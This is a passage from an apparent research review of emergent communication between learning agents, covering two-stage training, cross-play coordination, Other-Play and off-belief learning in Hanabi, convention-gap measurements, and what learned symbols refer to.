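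Before a code exists, agents get no reward for walking to a booth, but they can't form a code until both are in the booths. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the sender earns a bonus when its actions affect what the receiver observes, which happens only in the booths. A learning method that treats the partner's past moves as random keeps the agents from forming a convention during this stage. In the second, the agents switch to DIAL to develop a code.

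Five other methods, including the influence reward, never found the booth and stayed at 0.25. The two-stage method did far better than guessing, but removing either the bonus or DIAL reduced it to guessing. The result comes from four seeds. The method also needs a simulator to calculate the bonus, and the researchers chose when to switch stages by trial and error.

### Two bits for everyone

Agents may fail to find a code because the channel is too narrow. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), an engineered sender far outperformed a learned one, but the learned sender had only one bit per step, while the engineered one sent a vector of numbers. The paper describes attempts to widen the learned channel and suggests that a larger message space makes a code harder to find. Barrett's urn learners, by contrast, did better with a spare signal.

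Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, compared an engineered sender with a learned one at equal channel capacity. In each of their three simulated robot tasks, one agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values and the other has to act on it. Each sender chose one of four symbols per decision, which is 2 bits. The engineered sender followed a script that assigned one symbol to each value, and its listener had to learn what the symbols meant. The learned sender had to develop its own use for the symbols, with corrections passing back from the listener as in DIAL.

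In the first task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The two cannot touch. In the second, two robot arms hold a bar and must lift and carry it to a target only one of them knows. Friction connects them through the bar, but the researchers hid the bar and the partner's hand from each arm's sensors. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each constantly constrains the other. The table gives the average success over 25 seeds.

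| Task | Channel without the 2-bit limit | Engineered sender | Learned sender | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle (uncoupled) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Two arms (partially coupled) | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Two humanoids (rigidly coupled) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The silent vehicle scored zero because it had learned to stand still, so its score is misleading. A scripted vehicle that drives to a random sector succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Messages still help a great deal in this task, as seven kinds of learned sender all reached at least 93 per cent.

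In the task with two arms, the learned sender scored 0.068 ± 0.163 higher than silence, a difference that may be due to chance. The engineered sender scored 0.374 ± 0.125 higher than the learned one. Because most runs either largely succeeded or largely failed, Chauhan and Bera also averaged only the middle half of the runs, which gave 1.000 for the engineered sender, 0.482 for the learned one and 0.368 for silence. Bandwidth cannot explain the gap, since four symbols were enough for the engineered sender.

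The table also fits the account of safe actions. Silent arms succeeded about half the time, so a listener risked losing that success by reacting to meaningless symbols, while a silent vehicle had almost nothing to lose. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, and Chauhan and Bera did not test this explanation.

The researchers checked whether their learning method was to blame. In the task with two arms, RIAL reached 0.691, clearly better than silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. Another method of training discrete messages did no better than silence. In 11 runs, the agents shared one estimate of future reward during training, and the learned sender still reached only 0.531. The researchers tried Eccles and colleagues' bonuses, which were designed for this problem, only with the drone and the vehicle, where a code was already easy to find. We therefore don't know whether the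 bonuses would have helped in the task with two arms.

### Starting with a trained listener

A learned sender could fail because its channel cannot represent a good code, because training does not find one, or because further training destroys it. To separate these possibilities, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final networks of earlier runs that used the engineered sender. In these new runs, the listener already reacted to messages, but the sender had never learned to send any.

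Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Sixteen of the 25 seeds improved, two got worse and seven tied. The remaining gap to the engineered sender was 0.079, which is small enough to be due to chance. So a learned sender can represent a good code with four symbols, and the code can survive continued training. Chauhan and Bera conclude by elimination that the ordinary runs failed to discover such a code. In terms of the formula, the engineered sender had a full lean from the start, so its listener always had something to learn. The trained listener gave the new sender the same advantage.

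Chauhan and Bera acknowledge two confounds in the comparison. The new runs inherited both arms' motor skills as well as the trained listener, and they trained for 15 million steps beyond the 15 million already used to train the inherited networks. Either could have raised the score, so the gain of 0.295 does not measure the effect of the trained listener alone. The researchers report no runs that started from the networks of a silent pair, which would have supplied motor skills without a trained listener.

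The extra steps may matter more than they seem to. Chauhan and Bera report that learned senders used effectively one symbol until about 2 million steps, and that a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 could reach 0.98 by 13 million. This pattern is consistent with slow growth from two small leans. However, they did not test longer training from scratch, and every experiment used the same family of learning algorithms.

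### Bodies that carry the message

The two humanoids succeeded without a channel even though the researchers had blanked half of the second robot's observations. When the first robot moves towards the target, the handles pull on the second, which can sense through its own joints where the first is going.

Legged robots have used this effect outside simulation. In *PAINT* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026), a robot carries a load with a person or another robot and follows its partner's lead without a force sensor. The robot has a record of the commands it gave its arm and how its joints moved. Any movement that its motors and the arm's weight do not explain must come from the partner's push. A network learns to estimate that push from recent joint readings, and the robot moves accordingly. Several robots can use the same policy on one rigid load, because the load adds their pushes together.

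Chauhan and Bera point out that a common benchmark for learned communication divides a single robot body among several agents, each controlling some of its joints. These agents are as tightly coupled as possible, so experiments there may find little use for messages regardless of the learning method. The evidence that coupling decides the value of a channel is still mostly a comparison of three different tasks. A cleaner test would restore the second arm's view of the bar and check whether the channel stops mattering, but the researchers have not yet run it.

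### What an optimal message encodes

Chauhan and Bera also proved a theorem about the best possible code, which holds whatever method agents use to find it. An optimal message depends only on what affects the listener's choice, not on everything the sender sees. More precisely, let Ψ be a summary of how the sender's information changes the listener's beliefs and the value of its possible responses. Given Ψ, an optimal message *M* carries no further information about the sender's history *H*:

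I(*H*; *M* given Ψ, *U*) = 0

*U* is any randomness that the agents share. The theorem applies wherever the limit on message size actually constrains the sender.

Suppose the hidden target is in one of four equally likely places, two on the left and two on the right, and the listener only has to turn the correct way. Specifying the exact place takes 2 bits, but the listener needs only 1. With a one-bit message, the sender could separate left from right, or it could pair each left place with a right place. An observer trying to name the exact place would be right half the time with either code, but the listener would always turn the correct way with the first and would have to guess with the second.

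The proof is by contradiction. If a message revealed something beyond Ψ, the sender could replace it with one drawn at random from the messages that the code uses for the same Ψ. The listener would do just as well and the message would carry less information, so the original code could not have been optimal. In one small family of games, a code designed to reconstruct the state lost 47 per cent of the benefit that communication could add, though that figure applies only to those games.

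A second theorem shows that if the listener's mistaken beliefs tend to correct themselves, the loss from compressing messages grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

### Codes that relabelling cannot repair

The drone and the vehicle did learn a code, so Chauhan and Bera could test whether separately trained pairs had learned the same one. They paired each of the 25 drones with every vehicle from another run, for 600 combinations. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play to 0.144 in cross-play, which is worse than driving to a random sector.

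If the codes differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, reordering the four symbols would restore the lost success. The best single reordering for each pair recovered only 17 per cent of it, and a separate reordering for each context in the game recovered 15 per cent. A control with shuffled symbols, which should have recovered nothing, recovered 9 per cent. At least 77 per cent of the lost success was still missing after the best repair.

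The learned messages carry about as much information about the direction in which the vehicle should steer as about the sector. That agrees with the theorem, since the vehicle has to decide how to steer. It may also explain why reordering did so little, because two pairs that mix sector and direction differently have no symbols with matching meanings. A decoder fitted to one pair's messages identified the sector correctly 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for always guessing the most common sector. On another pair's messages, the decoder scored 27.1 per cent, and 41.6 per cent after reordering.

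According to a third theorem, optimal codes differ only by a relabelling of the symbols within each context, provided that no two different ways of dividing up the states are equally good. This condition does not always hold. In one small game that the researchers solved exactly, the best codes with two or four symbols were all relabellings of one another, but the best codes with three symbols formed two groups that no relabelling could connect.

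Chauhan and Bera do not count the failed repair as evidence against the theorem. Games ended as soon as the vehicle reached the goal, so two of the four contexts averaged only about nine and two recorded steps, and the reorderings fitted to them were mostly noise. The theorem also describes only optimal codes, and reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to reach one.

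## Can agents trained apart understand each other?

On an ungrounded channel, two agents from separate training runs have no reason to share a code. Lewis's game with *n* equally likely states and *n* symbols has *n*! perfect codes, which differ only in their labels. That makes two codes for two states, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. If a sender and a receiver have each settled on one of these codes at random, the receiver interprets a symbol correctly with probability 1/*n*, the same as guessing.

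*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) reports that agents trained apart find it very hard to understand each other, even with only ten possible signals, unless training gives their codes some structure that recurs in every run. The drone and vehicle with 2-bit messages also failed in cross-play, and their codes differed in more than which message had which meaning.

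Researchers call the problem of cooperating with a stranger at the first meeting *zero-shot coordination*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare it to the problem facing car makers whose self-driving vehicles will meet on the road. The makers can agree in advance on a training method, but not on what each vehicle will do in each situation.

### Preparing for a partner with other labels

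Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two agents trained apart each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1, but two agents trained apart that do this match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice for agents trained apart, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

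Their training method, *Other-Play*, leads agents to this choice. The designer lists the *symmetries* of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In each training game, an agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry. The agent chooses its policy π₁ to maximize

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₂ is the partner's policy, φ is the random relabelling and J is the expected reward. A habit that depends on a particular label fails in most of these games, so the agent drops it.

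Other-Play cannot create a code from arbitrary symbols in Lewis's game, because if the partner receives A and B swapped in half the games, no use of the symbols does better than guessing. Agents trained apart need something that distinguishes one code from the others. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses messages that differ in cost and meanings that differ in frequency. Suppose one meaning comes up 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and the two messages cost 1 and 2. Using the lower-cost message for the common meaning costs 1.3 on average, and the reverse costs 1.7. Two agents trained apart will find the same code if both look for the one with the lowest average cost.

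### Teaching a code within the game

Agents trained apart can also communicate with free, arbitrary symbols if they have time to establish a code and something they can both see. Cope and Schoots tested this with a game in which a teacher and a student see the same three objects one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. The teacher then sees one of the objects without the student and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the object.

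Agents trained in the ordinary way did not use the opportunity to teach. Each learned one code that it used in every game, and scored perfectly in self-play. In 30 pairings of agents that had not trained together, the student was right 39 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers then tried two forms of *channel randomisation*, which disrupts a code that agents carry over from one game to the next. *Channel permutation* randomly relabels the symbols before each game and keeps the new labels fixed until the game ends. The student can no longer memorize what a symbol means, so it has to learn from the teaching phase. Strangers trained this way succeeded 96 per cent of the time. However, the teacher can still send the same symbols in every game, and tests showed that it did not adapt to a code other than its own.

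In *message mutation*, the channel sometimes replaces a single symbol with a random one. The teacher has to notice which symbol the student received and use that one later. When the channel replaced symbols 30 per cent of the time, agents trained apart succeeded in 98 per cent of games, though this figure comes from only six pairings. When it replaced them every time, success fell to 49 per cent, because the teacher never learned to choose distinct symbols itself.

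Permutation took longer to train and needed more adjustment. Mutation needed extra training signals that rewarded the agents for following the code from the teaching phase, so the designer had to know when in the game teaching should happen. Knowing this is easy in this game but may be hard in a more complicated one. Both methods also depend on the shared view of the objects, which ties each symbol to something before the student has to use it.

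### Hints that are true by rule

If the rules guarantee a channel's content, agents trained apart have a starting point for understanding each other without any teaching. The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for learning agents.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The players work together to build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in another player's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which players recover mainly by discarding. The players lose one of their three lives if they play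 a card that does not fit its stack, and the game ends when they lose the third.

If a partner points to a card and says "green", the card is green, whoever the partner is. Players may have a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is playable. For them "green" also means "playable", although this is not in the rules. A stranger knows the literal meaning of the hint but may not know the convention.

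Good Hanabi players have to infer more from their partner's choice of hint than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player game allows at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards that have to be played.

Agents trained in self-play learn to communicate in ways that only their training partner understands. Hu and colleagues used a leading self-play method to train twelve agents on the card game Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one such pair, one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other interpreted it as "play your second card".

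Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them during training. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether their own cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

Shuffling the colours removes only conventions that treat one colour differently from another. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling does not remove. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a milder convention that Other-Play agents tend to learn, in which a hint about rank means the card is safe to play. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance.

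*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* varied the details of the training code and found that agents from different versions did about as well together as agents that differed only in their random seed. This is some evidence that cross-play between seeds can stand in for cross-play between separately written programs, but the study covered only one method, Other-Play, in one game, Yokai.

### Off-belief learning

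*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that stops agents from forming any arbitrary conventions. In ordinary training, the meaning of a hint depends on how the partner chooses hints, and the partner's choices depend on how the agent will interpret them. Many codes are consistent with this circular dependence, and which one the agents learn in a given run depends on chance. Off-belief learning removes the circular dependence by fixing in advance how agents interpret past actions.

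An agent cannot see the whole state of the game, so it needs a *belief*, a probability for each possible history *h*, including the hidden cards. Its *grounded belief* uses only what it has observed:

B(*h*) = P(*h*) ∏ P(*o*ₜ given *h*) ÷ Σ P(*h*′) ∏ P(*o*ₜ given *h*′)

Here *o*ₜ is the agent's observation at step *t*, and the sum runs over all possible histories *h*′. The formula starts from how likely each history was before the game, rules out those that conflict with the observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. An ordinary belief would also weight each history by the probability that the partner would have acted as it did in that history.

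Suppose a hint tells you that your card is green. From the cards you can see, you know it is the green 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. Only the 2 is playable, so your grounded belief that your card is playable is 25 per cent. If you also knew that your partner would give this hint 90 per cent of the time for a playable card and 10 per cent of the time for any other, your belief would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 75 per cent. If your partner chose hints at random, the hint would be equally likely for all four cards, so your belief would stay at 25 per cent.

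Off-belief learning therefore trains agents as follows:

1. The researchers start with a policy π₀ that acts at random, and train a network to predict a player's hidden cards on the assumption that all past actions came from π₀.
2. At each turn, the learning agent draws a possible hand from this network and imagines that it is the real one.
3. It simulates its own action and the partner's reply. In the simulation, the partner follows the policy that the agent is currently learning, π₁, so it plays competently, but it too interprets past actions as random.
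4. The agent updates its estimate of the action's value, *Q*, from the simulated result. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *T* is a small number called the temperature.

The assumption about future actions makes hints worthwhile. An agent that expected a random reply would have no reason to inform its partner. An off-belief agent expects its partner to use a hint's literal content well, so it learns to give hints whose literal content is useful.

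Hu and colleagues proved that this procedure has only one possible result for a given π₀ and temperature. The proof works backwards from the last turn, where there is no future to consider and π₀ fixes the belief, so the value of each action is fixed. Those values determine how the last player acts, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. The proof requires players to move one at a time. If two players choose a lever simultaneously, the method can end up at any of the matching pairs.

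The researchers can then repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of the random policy. The resulting level 2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level 1 agent, which gives hints because they are useful. Level 3 interprets them as those of level 2, and so on. Conventions return, but each level derives them from the one below instead of from chance. Each level also provably scores at least as well as the last, apart from a small loss that vanishes as the temperature approaches zero.

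### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a small game that has both kinds of channel. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but a barrier blocks Bob's view. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off with no effect on the score, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5. They share all the points.

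The light is an ungrounded channel, and removing the barrier is a grounded one. Ten pairs trained in self-play all learned to use the light and scored 10 with their own partners. Some pairs turned the light on for the dog and others for the cat, so when agents from different pairs played together, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10.

A level 1 off-belief Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and every pair scores 5, whether or not its agents trained together.

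An older method, the *cognitive hierarchy*, also starts from a random player but trains each level as the best reply to the levels below. The first Alice it trains expects Bob to guess at random even after he sees the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point. Higher levels adopted an arbitrary use of the light without ever discovering the barrier.

In this game too, separate runs of off-belief learning began to differ at higher levels. Some situations rarely occur at the level below, so the estimates of what an action means in those situations are noisy, and the next level amplifies the noise.

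### Scores with and without convention

In Hanabi, the literal players did surprisingly well. The table gives average scores in the two-player game. The last column shows scores when playing with an agent trained to imitate human players, using records from an online game site.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
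| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score of 20.92 shows how well a team can do when it uses only the literal information in hints. These agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. Most of the others were cards whose rank they knew and that were safe to play whatever their colour. The agents scored almost as well when paired with agents trained separately, as the theory predicts.

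The higher levels recover the three points that literal play gives up, and strangers can still cooperate if they used the same method, because they then derive the same conventions. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with one trained to favour hints about colour and one that favoured hints about rank. From level 1 to level 4, the score with the colour agent rose from 13.21 to 21.78. The score with the rank agent rose from 10.83 at level 1 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 by level 4. The derived conventions evidently suit some strangers better than others.

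### The convention gap

Cross-play scores show that agents rely on conventions, but not which ones or how much. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure this reliance by comparing how often plays fail with how often they should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints. For each play, they calculate the probability of failure from the hints and the cards the player can see. In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit that description and three are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8.

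The *convention gap* is the average of the literal failure probabilities of a set of plays minus their actual failure rate. If five plays have literal failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4. If one of the five fails, the actual rate is 0.2 and the gap is 20 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player acts only on what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

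*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) places the off-belief agents and human players on this scale. The human games came from a public website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
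| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1 agents. Most of the increase in apparent risk comes from the convention that a colour hint such as "green" also means "playable". At level 5, a card played immediately after a hint about its colour should fail 41.1 per cent of the time if the hint is taken literally, but it fails 0.8 per cent of the time. These plays account for about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual failure rates at level 5.

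A gap can arise without any agreed convention. If a partner prefers to point out playable cards, those cards will succeed more often than the literal calculation predicts, even if the player infers nothing from the preference. This may be why level 1 has a small positive gap. The gap is evidence of positive signalling but does not establish positive listening. Fukushima and colleagues have some separate evidence that people listen. When human pairs played a card, the card with the lowest literal risk in the player's hand would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, but the card they chose failed only 5.3 per cent of the time.

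The gap does not measure skill either. The human players have a larger gap than Level 5 but average fewer points a game, 18.52 against 24.16. A player who plays only fully identified cards has a gap of zero and never loses a life.

### Hints that point to another card

On most kinds of play, the human gap resembled that of the agents from level 2 upwards. The clearest difference was in *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. Human players call one version the *finesse*. In an example from Bard and colleagues, the first player tells the third, "this card is a 2". The third player will probably assume it is the white 2, which is playable, but it is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. The second player can see the red 2 and infers that the hint would be misleading unless they hold the red 1, usually as their newest card, and play it first.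 The hint therefore leads to two plays, though it touched only one of the cards.

In the two-player games, people regularly played a card right after a colour hint that had touched a different one. When no hint had ever touched the card they played, its literal risk of failure was 69.6 per cent, but it failed only 5.7 per cent of the time. Plays that followed a colour hint to another card made up 2.64 per cent of human plays, with a gap of +61.3 points, and 0.28 per cent of level 5 plays, with a gap of +13.7 points. No level of the hierarchy used such hints regularly. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the hierarchy may be unable to express them, because each level interprets a hint only through what the level below would have meant by it, and the lowest level gives hints with no intended meaning. More levels may therefore not help. The people had learned the finesse from their community.

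### Blocking a convention

Fukushima and Puphal also tested what the agents lose without their conventions. They prevented level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a hint about its colour, so the agents took their next best action instead. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents mostly kept the convention but used it later, and the share of plays on cards hinted at earlier rose from 34 to 66 per cent. When the researchers prevented the agents from playing a card at any time while they knew only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

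They then sorted the level 5 plays into about a hundred types of situation and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, and blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Blocking the largest of the eight lowered it by 0.39, but blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so most of that loss came from the disruption. A convention can thus account for much of the gap and still be easy to replace. The agents also could not retrain, so the figures overstate what they would lose if they could adapt.

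### What literal play costs

Literal play gives up half of the possible reward in the game with the pet and about three points of 24 in Hanabi, but it works with any partner who knows the rules. Relying on a convention is better only if the partner is likely enough to share it. In the pet game, if Bob interprets the light as Alice intends with probability *q* and always guesses, they earn 20*q* − 10 on average, so signalling beats removing the barrier only when *q* is above 75 per cent.

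Conventions can also mislead when only one agent follows them. Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 agents with level 1 agents, which choose hints for their literal content. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 agents scored with each other. The level 5 agent still treated colour hints as a signal to play, and the cards it played right after them failed 13.3 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent.

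People make the same mistake with AI partners. Fukushima and colleagues studied games in which people played with one of three programs. Two chose hints by reasoning about how the person would respond, and the third did not. Calculated from literal information alone, the risk that the cards people played would fail was about the same with each program, at 38 to 41 per cent. The cards actually failed 14.4 and 17.6 per cent of the time with the first two programs and 34.4 per cent with the third. Cards that no hint had pointed to failed 84.3 per cent of the time across all three programs, above the literal risk of 72.2 per cent. With human partners, such cards failed only 22.3 per cent of the time.

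Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave the pet game to language models, which can play from a description without training. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean the cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, each reasoning that its choice was the usual or natural one. When all the models received the same short instruction to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, they consistently removed the wall and earned the 5 points.

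The same instruction made the models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play, and they kept choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would have the same effect, since an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random ignores any code the partner has just taught it. A level 1 student in the game of Cope and Schoots would learn nothing from its teacher. Hayler and colleagues still prefer too much caution to a confident misunderstanding. That preference is reasonable when a mistake loses 10 points and the barrier loses 5, but it gives agents no way to start from the literal meaning and add conventions as they get to know a partner.

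## What do learned messages refer to?

In Hanabi, a player who receives the hint "green" knows it refers to color, because the rules define what hints mean. On an ungrounded channel, an observer has to infer which property a symbol refers to from how the agents use it. This was easy in Lewis's game, where a signal could stand for only two states and the designer had listed both. A photograph has thousands of properties. A symbol that reliably leads a listener to a picture of a beaver may depend on the animal, the water around it or the brightness of one corner, and the agents earn the same reward in each case.

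### Agents that could communicate about noise

The researchers who introduced the neural referential game, in which a symbol picks out one of two photographs, knew of this problem and added a version in which the sender and receiver see different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so that the agents cannot rely on details of a single picture. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions in *How agents see things* to find out what the networks had learned. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object and 100 symbols, and trained each version with 100 random seeds.

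The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers produced by another network, already trained to recognise objects. Each agent then converted that list into its own internal representation. The researchers calculated how similar every pair of pictures was in the sender's representation, did the same for the receiver, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents ranked the pairs identically.

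When the sender and receiver saw the same photographs, 96 of the 100 runs succeeded. In these runs, the sender's and receiver's similarities between pictures had a correlation of 0.98, but each agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original input. The agents agreed about which pictures were alike, often in ways a person would not. Two avocados with a similarity of 0.82 in the input had a similarity of −0.27 for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. When the agents saw different photographs, only 19 runs succeeded, and the agents' similarities again matched each other (0.90) much better than the input (about 0.4).

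Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers. The table gives the best run's success rates in each version; guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on shared photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random numbers depict nothing, so the agents must have been using some property unrelated to kinds of object. The 83 per cent score does show that the symbols reflected something that different pictures of the same kind of object have in common, though it may not be something a person would name.

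In a further test on noise, the researchers swapped which input was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs. They concluded that the sender compares the two inputs, so a symbol might mean something like "the one with more of this". The swap is weak evidence for that, because a sender that named the target without comparing it to the other input would also usually change its symbol. Keeping the target and replacing the other input would distinguish the two explanations.

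*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points to another way agents can succeed without concepts. They can develop a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from low-level details and differs between pictures but doesn't describe what they show. A hash would work even when the sender sees only the target and the receiver must find it among 128 pictures.

### Why the goal matters

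Whether a code has to group similar things together depends on what the receiver must do with the message. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, define a code as *semantically consistent* if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs chosen at random:

E[ ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖² given S(*x*₁) = S(*x*₂) ] < E[ ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖² ]

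Here S(*x*) is the message for input *x*, and the bars denote the distance between inputs.

Suppose four equally common objects have temperatures of −2, −1, 1 and 2 degrees, and the sender has two messages. In a *reconstruction* game, the receiver must state the object's temperature, and its loss is the square of its error. Its best reply to a message is the average temperature of the objects that share it, so its expected loss is the average variance within a message. A code that minimizes this loss groups objects with similar temperatures.

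In a *discrimination* game, the receiver sees the target and a distractor drawn at random from the same four objects. If the sender would have used the other message for the distractor, the receiver picks the target. Otherwise it has to guess. With any code that assigns two objects to each message, the receiver guesses half the time, so it succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

| Objects with message A | Objects with message B | Success in discrimination | Average squared error in reconstruction | Semantically consistent? |
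|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 75% | 0.25 | Yes |
| −2, 1 | −1, 2 | 75% | 2.25 | Yes, barely |
| −2, 2 | −1, 1 | 75% | 2.5 | No |

A code that pairs −2 with 2 is useless for reconstruction, because a receiver with no message would have the same average squared error of 2.5. In discrimination it is as good as any other, because success depends on how many objects share a message, not which ones. Semantic consistency is a weak requirement, since the code in the middle row meets it with a message that covers both −2 and 1.

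Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent, provided that a consistent code is available and the receiver can learn any reply. They also proved that optimal codes for discrimination can be inconsistent. If distractors always belong to a different category from the target, the best codes tend to use the same messages for objects of one category. If distractors always belong to the same category as the target, the sender does better by using different messages for objects within a category.

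The researchers then trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and of handwritten digits, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They compared the variance among pictures that shared a message with the variance after randomly reassigning the pictures to messages. To compare the two goals, they also had every receiver find the target among 41 pictures.

| Pictures | Training goal | Target found | Reduction in variance compared with random assignment |
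|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 18% |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88% | 64% |
| Digits | Discrimination | 79% | 31% |

Reconstruction gave more consistent codes than discrimination in both cases, even on the shapes, where discrimination agents found the target almost twice as often as reconstruction agents. But the discrimination codes were more consistent than random ones, so a goal that permits arbitrary groupings does not necessarily produce them. In theory, discrimination agents should spread their inputs evenly over as many messages as possible, but they used only 402 different messages for the digits, compared with 2,524 for reconstruction agents. The researchers could not explain why.

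The results also depend on how one measures similarity. Distance between raw pixels can be a poor guide to what pictures show, so Ben Zion and colleagues measured distance between the outputs of a trained image network in their experiments.

### Topographic similarity

Semantic consistency compares inputs that share a message. *Topographic similarity*, the most common measure of structure in learned codes, also compares inputs with different messages. For every pair of inputs, one measures the distance between the inputs and the distance between their messages. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. Message distance is usually the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.

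Suppose a sender describes four objects with two symbols each. It could use either of these codes:

| Object | Attribute code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD |
| Blue circle | BC | BC |
| Blue square | BD | AD |

In the attribute code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the mixed code, the second symbol also gives the shape, but A as the first symbol means red if the object is a circle and blue if it is a square. The next table lists the number of differences for each pair of objects.

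| Pair | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, attribute code | Symbols that differ, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

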